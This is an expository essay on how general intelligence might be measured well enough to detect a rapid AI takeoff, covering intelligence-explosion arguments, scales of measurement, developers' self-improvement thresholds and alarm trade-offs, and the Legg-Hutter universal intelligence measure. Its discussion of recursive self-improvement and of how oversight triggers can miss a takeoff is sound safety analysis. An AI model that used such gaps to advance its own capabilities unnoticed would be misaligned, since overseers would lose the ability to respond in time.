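# Measuring general intelligence well enough to detect a rapid increase in an AI system

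## Why an intelligence takeoff cannot be detected without a measure

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks. A program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else lacks it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the same ability in a machine, at about the human level or above. Definitions differ beyond that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked. It counts a system as AGI if the system can do most economically valuable work, in many fields, at least as well as people do. The systems that might qualify are frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Testers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks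 with a scoring rule.

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than it did before. The usual explanation for a possible takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. But either can occur without the other. Capability could jump because a company bought ten times as many chips, with no AI doing any research. AI could also do most of the research while capability kept rising at its old pace, because the remaining problems had become harder.

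### From Good's argument to a rate of growth

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is work of that kind, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought this unquestionable, but his argument establishes only that each machine is better than its maker, not by how much. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, the machines could keep getting better forever and still not improve much overall.

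In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the premise needed to fill this gap. He uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. To get from AI+ to AI++, Good's reasoning needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, on which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. If the gains instead halve each time, as in Chalmers's own example, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain is only about 21%, however many generations there are. In both cases every system is more intelligent than the one that designed it, so people who knew only that could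 not tell which case they were in.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that growth assumptions of this kind lack support. He is attacking the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average human. That phrase means ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much of something, and neither side can establish its case without saying what that something is. Chalmers's own definition of an intelligence explosion raises the same need. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to commentators two years after his original paper, defines it as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above human levels, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. Calling the increase rapid is a claim about how a quantity changes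 over time. The definition also says what causes the increase, which scores alone will not settle.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the argument widely known, wrote the speed into a formula:

dI/dt = O / R

In Bostrom's model, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first the effort comes from human researchers. Past a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so optimization power grows as the system becomes more intelligent. He sorted takeoffs by how long they take to go from human level to superintelligence: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast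 one.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, which rejects the argument, Benthall (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way and gives no units for any of the formula's three terms. This gap matters when the formula is used to predict growth. If effort is O = aI + b, where aI is the system's contribution and b is that of outside researchers, and recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = (aI + b)/k and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises with intelligence, R = cI + k, perhaps because the easy improvements are made first, then the rate approaches the constant a/c as I grows, so growth becomes linear and there is no explosion.

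While cI is still small compared with k, the two models give nearly the same curve. Telling them apart requires later measurements of I in a constant unit, and an independent measurement of the effort. Without the effort measurement, no data could contradict the formula, because R could be set to whatever value makes the two sides equal.

Benthall sets general intelligence aside and studies prediction, a task that any intelligent system must perform. A system that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to pick better starting beliefs, and it must get better data from the outside world. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone will not produce an intelligence explosion. This narrower question is easier to answer, but the argument doesn't establish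 how far present systems are from the limit, and Benthall leaves open how hard it will be to acquire more hardware and data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes the other side. He asks how much more cognitive work an AI gets back when it invests cognitive work in improving its hardware or its algorithms. He illustrates the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The pile's behavior depended on k (no relation to the constant above), the average number of neutrons that one neutron gives rise to through the fissions it causes. A chain reaction dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one.

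For AI, a return well below one means what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which work w produces an improvement of only log(w) and reinvesting that improvement adds almost nothing. A return slightly above one gives something like the world economy, which grows exponentially and would gradually speed up as AI took on more of the labour. A return far above one gives the explosion, in which an AI rewrites its own software or acquires vastly more computing power without waiting for a new chip factory.

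The pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Reading an instrument once a minute was enough to track Fermi's reaction but would have been far too slow for the faster one.

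Yudkowsky stresses that Fermi knew what was coming because he understood uranium atoms. Had Fermi merely extended the line on his neutron graph while piling on bricks, he would have put the students of Chicago in danger. Yudkowsky adds that nobody understands cognitive algorithms in that way, and he is right that a trend line alone is a poor guide to a process whose workings are unknown. But this does not show that we can do without the line. Even Fermi, who could predict from theory when the reaction would sustain itself, used a pen recorder to confirm that it had.

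### An explosion without intelligence

Intelligence may not be a single quantity that such a line could plot. Many psychologists believe in a general factor behind human cognitive abilities, others think it is a statistical artefact, and even if it is real in humans, the human pattern of abilities need not carry over to machines. Chalmers answers this worry by replacing intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is any self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionally better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science, and that rises if G rises far enough. If people can create systems with more G than they have, and no disaster or decision to stop intervenes, then G explodes and raises H too. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H.

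Chalmers's approach works rather well as a defence of the argument for an intelligence explosion, but it is much less useful to an observer who wants to know whether one is under way. In his formal version, G assigns every system a positive number, and G′ is the highest value of G that a system can give to another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if humans can build something with more G than they have and if, throughout the line of systems that follows, a system with twice the G of another has at least twice its G′ (and likewise for any other ratio). Because this definition depends on ratios, an observer would have to know by what factor this year's model programs better than last year's, not just that it does.

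The observer also cannot safely watch H and ignore G. Chalmers requires only that H follow G loosely, so that a large enough increase in G always yields some increase in H. In one of his illustrations, a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows 10% a generation, that takes 73 generations, and for many of them H might hardly move while G was already taking off. The observer also has to know which capacity G is, whereas the argument works as long as some suitable G exists. Someone who tracked only programming skill could miss an explosion driven by advances in chip design.

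### Level, rate and change of rate

Suppose the observer has chosen a capacity and can score it. The level is the score at one date. The rate is how much the score rises in a given period, and the change of rate is how much that rise grows or shrinks from one period to the next. The table gives invented yearly scores for the best models of two developers, A and B.

| Year | A: score | A: gain over the year | B: score | B: gain over the year | B: change in the gain |
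|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 60 | – | – |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 65 | 5 | – |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 75 | 10 | +5 |
| 4 | 130 | 10 | 95 | 20 | +10 |
| 5 | 140 | 10 | 135 | 40 | +20 |

In year 3, developer A is far ahead of developer B, and both have gained ten points since the year before. Only B's progress is speeding up, but comparing their scores or gains for that year would not show this. A ranking of models would still put A first in year 5.

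Measuring a level takes one score, a rate takes two, and a change in rate takes three, and the possible error grows at each step. If each score could be off by 5 points, a yearly gain could be off by 10 and a change in that gain by 20. In the worst case, error alone could account for the +20 in B's last row.

Impressions are little help in detecting a takeoff. Someone who tries a new model can judge its level only against their memory of earlier ones. Sarma and colleagues report that even forecasters with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon AGI will come. AI researchers have also misjudged progress. Chalmers describes a long series of optimistic predictions by the pioneers of successive methods, followed by disappointment, and Good himself expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

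A single striking achievement is firmer evidence than an impression, but it shows the level a system has reached, not how fast it got there. If a certain proof requires a score of 100, a model at 99 will fail and a model at 101 will succeed, whether the two-point gain took a week or a year. Chalmers observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. He gives this as a reason to expect gains in ability to compound, but it is also a reason not to judge the size of a gain by the size of what it produces.

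### Four requirements for a usable measure

A measure that could reveal a takeoff has to keep working above the human level. Most benchmarks do not work for long. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Scores flatten near the ceiling even when the systems are improving rapidly, so a takeoff would look like a slowdown. Comparing AI systems with people becomes difficult at about the same point, because there is no human performance above that of the best human to compare them with.

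The measure also needs a unit that represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, Developer A's score in the table rises by a steady ten points a year. A is slowing down if we take the logarithm of the scores, and accelerating if every ten points represents a doubling of some underlying ability. All three scales put the models in the same order, so a ranking cannot show which scale is right. Chalmers responds by admitting only measures that fit intuitions about intelligence. That may be good enough for a claim that machines will end up far above people, but it is too loose for a claim that progress has become faster, which needs a unit defined by something outside the test, such as working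 time or money. Whoever designs the measure must also decide whether a model that does the same work ten times as fast has improved. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence, though he grants that a large gain in speed would bring some of the effects of an explosion.

Measurements must also be frequent enough to catch a takeoff. Three yearly scores span two years, and what Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff could begin and end in that time. No testing schedule would help with a takeoff that lasts minutes to days. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They want several indicators tracked in real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance, and systems that can detect a sudden break as well as extend a trend.

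Finally, the measure has to cover systems that the public cannot use. If AI is improving AI, the models that matter are the ones the developer uses internally, which it may release much later or never. Results from public models therefore reflect the timing of product launches as well as the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues consider the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They think the frontier laboratories are best placed to track it, and expect outside estimates to be far less reliable. They also want capability testing to be based outside those laboratories. These aims conflict because the people with access to the unreleased models have a commercial interest in the result. A laboratory that published such figures alone might put itself at a disadvantage, so they propose voluntary commitments across the industry, or information-sharing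 agreements that governments would help to arrange, with standard formats for the readings.

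## Deciding in advance what increase would count as rapid

Suppose the longest task that the best AI model can finish would take a skilled person one hour this year, two hours next year, then four, then eight. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because the yearly gains are one, two and four, but it is steady if measured in doublings, because there is one every year. Progress can also be measured in mistakes per hour. If the model fails at longer tasks because it makes a mistake after an average of one, two, four and eight hours of work, its rate is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 mistakes an hour, and progress is slowing because each year's improvement is half the size of the last.

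These counts are all valid, but each assumes a different definition of steady progress: a fixed number of extra hours a year, a fixed doubling time, or a fixed fall in mistakes. Anyone who wants to detect a takeoff has to choose a definition before the results come in, because choosing afterwards makes it possible to get almost any answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses chess programs as a real example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Researchers usually rate these programs by Elo score. Their scores have risen roughly linearly, and some papers conclude that the programs improve only linearly. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains a steady 50 points a year improves its odds against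 a fixed opponent by about 33% a year, which is exponential growth. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the linear or the exponential description is better.

### What each kind of scale allows

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale, such as a ranking of models, shows only order, so any rescaling that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the unit and zero point are arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as time in hours, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one task twice as long as another.

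We need only an interval scale of intelligence to claim that progress has become faster, though we would need a ratio scale to claim that a machine is a thousand times as intelligent as a person. We can measure the change in pace by the acceleration factor, which is the slope of capability after some date divided by the slope before it. The factor stays the same if we change the scale's unit or zero point, because when we replace every score x with ax + b, the b disappears when we subtract one score from another, and the a multiplies both slopes and cancels when we divide them.

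A nonlinear rescaling does not. Suppose the task length goes from one hour to two in the first year, and from two to eight in the second.

| Scale | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 | First gain | Second gain | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Minutes | 60 | 120 | 480 | 60 | 360 | 6 |
| Doublings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistakes per hour (a fall is a gain) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

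Switching from hours to minutes doesn't change the measured acceleration, but on the scales in the other rows, the sixfold acceleration becomes a twofold one and then a slowdown. A rule such as "raise the alarm when progress is twice as fast" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the scale.

One way to justify a choice of scale is by how well it predicts other outcomes. If each doubling of task length goes with about the same rise in several unrelated outcomes, such as exam results and the share of real software jobs completed, that is a reason to measure progress in doublings. It is only a partial reason, because the choice of scale for those outcomes also needs justifying.

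Another answer is to define a step by the computing power needed to achieve it. One step could be the improvement that ten times as much computing power would have produced with the methods of some fixed year, so that better methods count as extra computing power. Researchers call this effective compute. It suits the question about takeoff fairly well, because it measures how quickly a developer makes improvements that used to need a known amount of input. But Ord points out that even a system with unlimited effective compute might do badly in fields where nobody has a clean way to grade the output automatically, so this measure could rise sharply while important abilities did not improve.

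The third candidate is the economic value of what a model can do, which is measured in money and is what many people care about. But it depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt the model. It can jump when a model becomes slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, so an acceleration in economic value might reflect faster adoption rather than faster growth in intelligence.

No scale is best in every respect, so it is sensible to name two or three in advance and compute the factor of increase on each. A doubling on all of them is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the units.

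### Takeoff speed by the calendar and by the economy

Bostrom defines takeoff speed by the time from human level to superintelligence, which avoids much of this problem. Rescaling cannot change the date on which a system passes a given mark, so his definition needs only an ordinal scale with two agreed marks. But we learn the speed only when a system passes the upper mark. One year after machines reach human level, an observer who relies on this definition cannot distinguish a two-year takeoff from a twenty-year one.

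In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes slow from fast takeoff by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. If output grew by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years, it would be 2.4 times as large after four years, and the takeoff would count as slow whatever came next. If output grew by 3% a year until one year in which it doubled, the takeoff would be fast.

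"Slow" is relative here. At 3% a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, far beyond anything in the record of world output. Christiano's definition gives people something to watch for, and the choice of currency doesn't matter because the definition compares output with earlier output. But it has two defects as an alarm. The warning comes only after four years of growth, and AI that a developer uses only for its own research adds very little to world output, so the research could speed up a great deal before world output grew noticeably faster.

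### Why growth to infinity needs ever shorter generations

Some models of an intelligence explosion go further than any of these definitions, with a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. Such a curve has a vertical asymptote, a line it approaches and never crosses. Ord calls this singular growth and asks what it would take. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is capability and k and r are constants. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time. For example, if k = 1, r = 2 and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinite at t = 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The claim is that the curve might fit well for a while before something stops it.

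In the equation, every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, a person or an AI system has to design and train the next system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Now suppose capability rises in steps, with each generation adding the square of the current value, as in the example above. Starting from 1, the series is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806. If each generation takes six months, A reaches 1806 after two years. A grows very fast, but it is finite on every date. The same is true under any rule of improvement if generations cannot be shorter than some minimum length, because only a limited number of them fit into a given period and each adds a finite amount.

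For A to reach infinity by a certain date, infinitely many generations must fit in before it, so their lengths have to shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite total. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total grows without limit. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, so A could pass every finite level within that time even if it rose by only one unit per generation. Ord cites a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes half a year, and the process ends after four years.

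Doubling time, which is easy to confuse with generation time, depends on both how long a loop takes and how much it achieves. In the series above, the doubling time falls from six months to about one month by the fourth generation, although every generation still takes six months. A doubling time that falls towards zero means growth is faster than exponential, but does not imply an asymptote.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, better pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else changes. His best guess is that an explosion would start with exponential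 growth at human speed, followed by a period of rising growth rates as machines take over the research, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

Generation time has the great advantage of being measured in days, so it needs no scale of intelligence. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report it. Someone would still have to decide which of the many loops to time.

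An asymptote, by contrast, is a poor criterion for a rapid increase. Ord gives the case of a measure A that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date even though the growth looks explosive. Without strong assumptions about the equation, no finite run of data can show whether a curve has an asymptote, because that depends on the curve's whole future course. Choosing between a measure and its logarithm makes no difference here, because if one grows without limit by some date, so does the other. A measure can also go to infinity harmlessly. For example, the average time between a system's failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%, but the system may only be perfect at a limited set of tasks.

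Progress can be dangerous even if its curve has no asymptote. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. A practical trigger can therefore be a multiple of an earlier pace of progress.

### The triggers that companies have written down

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses such a multiple in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In February 2026 the company set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later conceded that readers could take this to mean either doubled progress in capabilities or doubled researcher productivity. The difference is large, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

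Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, measures progress by capabilities. It also replaces the 2018 to 2024 baseline with a hypothetical one, the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Anthropic described the revision as mostly a clarification, but the new baseline is a real change. It replaces a pace that anyone with the data can look up with an estimate of how fast a laboratory would be moving today if its staff had no AI help, which nobody can observe.

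Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective since July 8, keeps the hypothetical baseline and adds a historical one, the fastest progress the company has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. The pace must be double both baselines. Suppose a capability index once rose by 15 points a year without AI help and would now rise by 8 without it because the remaining problems are harder, but actually rises by 16 because AI does much of the work. That increase crosses the threshold under the April wording, since 16 is twice 8, but the July wording would require 30 points.

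Anthropic made the change with this sort of case in mind. The company reasons that if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue as it is, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That seems right for a takeoff alarm, but it means AI could take over most of a laboratory's research without meeting this condition. Anthropic has a separate condition for the extreme case, in which its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

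Anthropic names "AI aggregate capabilities" as its unit but does not specify an index. A footnote gives some guidance. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold increase overall, then double the rate of progress means something like an 81-fold increase, or two baseline years of growth in one. In effect, the company is counting in multiples, like the observer who counted doublings of task length. But the footnote is about inputs to AI, so applying it to a threshold for capabilities would take a further assumption.

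Anthropic sets no minimum time for which the doubled pace must last. It defines the rate by a year's progress, but it need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so it does not have to wait a year, or even for the first fast result. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company must also find it plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research, and likely that a continued trend would bring further acceleration. It gives no figure for "substantially" and no method for estimating the hypothetical baseline.

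OpenAI used a larger multiple in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework set the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement at fully automated AI research and gave two ways to recognise it. One was an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other was a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gave four weeks as an example of this faster pace, which had to be sustained for several months. OpenAI revised its rules in 2026, so the 2025 text is best read as an example of how to build a trigger.

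| Trigger | Baseline | Unit | Multiple | How long the pace must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Progress in 2018–2024 | Unclear: capabilities or productivity | 2 | One year, by implication |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Expected pace without significant AI help | Aggregate capabilities | 2 | No minimum |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The faster of that pace and the best observed without significant AI help | Aggregate capabilities | 2 | No minimum |
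| OpenAI, April 2025 | Progress in 2024 | A generational improvement | 5 | Several months |

OpenAI's baseline was easier to check than Anthropic's, since 2024 is over and the models exist, but its unit was harder to apply. To apply the rule to later models, someone has to decide which later improvement equals the step from o1 to o3. That requires an interval scale, which two model names don't provide. The "several months" condition was also a drawback, because if it meant twelve weeks, AI would have advanced by 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace before the company could declare that the faster pace had lasted.

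### A false alarm against a late one

That lost time is the main harm from a late alarm, and the harm grows with the speed of the takeoff. If progress doubles in speed and the alarm comes six months late, a year's worth of progress at the old pace has already happened. At ten times the old pace, the same delay covers five years' worth. OpenAI warned in the 2023 version of its framework that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*). Ord adds that safety research and public deliberation would probably not speed up as much as capabilities, that society would have less chance to learn from moderately powerful systems if each release were a bigger jump, and that the leading developer's margin over a rival a few months behind would widen.

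How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic's earlier policy had a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this policy in 2026, arguing in part that pausing alone makes little sense while competitors race ahead. It says that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that more careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument suits Anthropic's interest in continuing development, though that doesn't make it wrong.

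Under the July rules, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or if it has strong evidence that its closest competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Otherwise the consequences are milder, such as outside review of any significantly redacted risk report covering the models in question.

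A rich company, at least, can tolerate shorter delays. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved dozens of staff to work on security and monitoring, according to HuffPost Greece, in *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it. A developer can survive a few false alarms that each cause a two-month delay, but one that makes it lose its place at the frontier would be much more damaging. Repeated false alarms of any kind would also teach people to ignore the next one.

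The trigger for responding should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a takeoff is under way. Let F be the harm from responding if it is not, and L the extra harm from failing to respond if it is. Responding is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + L). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should respond only when a takeoff is more likely than not. If failing to respond is nine times as bad as responding to a false alarm, any probability above 10% is enough.

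Different responses have different values of F, so using a single trigger for all of them is a mistake. More frequent testing and outside review impose little burden and make sense even when the probability of a rapid increase is low, while a long pause needs stronger evidence. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding consequences.

The required degree of confidence also has to be written down in advance. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result would not trigger a rule that requires a best estimate of at least 2, or one that requires the whole interval to be above 2. It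 would trigger a rule that applies whenever a doubling is a serious possibility. Anthropic's policy does not specify which of these rules applies.

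## Measures defined over every possible task

Anthropic's threshold depends on a measure of aggregate capabilities that the company has not specified. The most ambitious way to specify one is to define intelligence over every task that a computer could set, so that nobody has to choose which tasks count. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known definition of this kind in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). They reduce a range of psychologists' definitions to one sentence, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then express each part of it mathematically.

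### Building the formula

An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent deals with, from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole world. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. Since the environment determines what earns a reward, almost any task fits this format, and nobody has to explain the task in words, much as animal trainers use treats to teach.

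In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a game in which an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best agent always guesses one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

The agent's success in an environment μ is its expected total reward, V. Agents are hard to compare this way when the game may never end. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 every turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much we value early rewards. Researchers usually settle this with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but each factor gives a different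 measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. V is then always between 0 and 1, and each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If preferring simple hypotheses is part of intelligence, then a test should reward it on average, which means giving simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic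 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop will print it. A trillion coin tosses almost always have a very high K, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is the weighted sum over all the environments:

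Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here is the calculation for a world with only three environments and two agents, a chess program and a simple learner that repeats whatever earned reward before. All the numbers are invented, and describing the rules of chess takes far more than ten bits.

| Environment | K | Weight | V of chess program | V of simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find which of two buttons pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
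| Alternate between two buttons | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Win at chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum Υ** | | | **0.157** | **0.275** |

The learner scores much higher, though it is hopeless at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise give a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, because it would miss even trivial patterns in anything else. They rank agents that remember two turns above those that remember one, and agents that plan two turns ahead above those that maximize only the next reward. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

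The score does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter would give full marks to an enormous table of stored answers if it performed well on every task. That is defensible as a definition, but it means an AI's score would not rise if it only became faster.

### Why nobody can compute the sum

A tester could handle an infinite list of environments by sampling it, and endless games by stopping early. K is a harder problem, because no program can compute it. If one could, we could add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. The whole program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

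We can look for shorter and shorter programs that produce an environment, but we can't in general be sure that we have found the shortest. Some of the shorter candidates will still be running when we give up on them, and there is no general method for determining which would eventually stop.

One way around this is to use a different definition of complexity, such as one by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo used it in the C-test, a set of letter series graded by complexity. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 (the answer is m), and a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 (the answer is g). Levin's definition makes the grading computable but very slow, since finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. The C-test also doesn't test action, because someone solving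 a letter series never has to explore or give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

### Sampling programs instead of adding them up

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) avoids computing K by using randomly generated programs as environments. If we generate a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs turn up more often and we don't need to add weights. An agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, is its average reward over the sampled programs.

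Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth symbol for randomness. On each turn the program reads the agent's past actions and produces an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, which removed about a tenth of the programs and meant they didn't have to determine which ones would ever stop. The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

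The researchers tested six kinds of agent. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every reward. The last, MC-AIXI, is a practical approximation to AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. In episodes of 100,000 turns, the order from worst to best was Random, Freq, the three Q-learners from simplest to most refined, and MC-AIXI, as the researchers expected. In shorter episodes, every agent that learns scored lower, and MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, no longer ranked first. The ranking therefore depends partly on how long the agents are allowed to practise.

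Legg and Veness also tested whether MC-AIXI's AIQ would rise as they made the agent more powerful in steps. Letting it simulate more futures before each move consistently raised the score. Letting it use more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure. They suspect that more history might have helped if the episodes had exceeded 50,000 turns. An observer could not have told from the flat scores alone whether the agent had stopped improving or the test had failed to detect its improvement.

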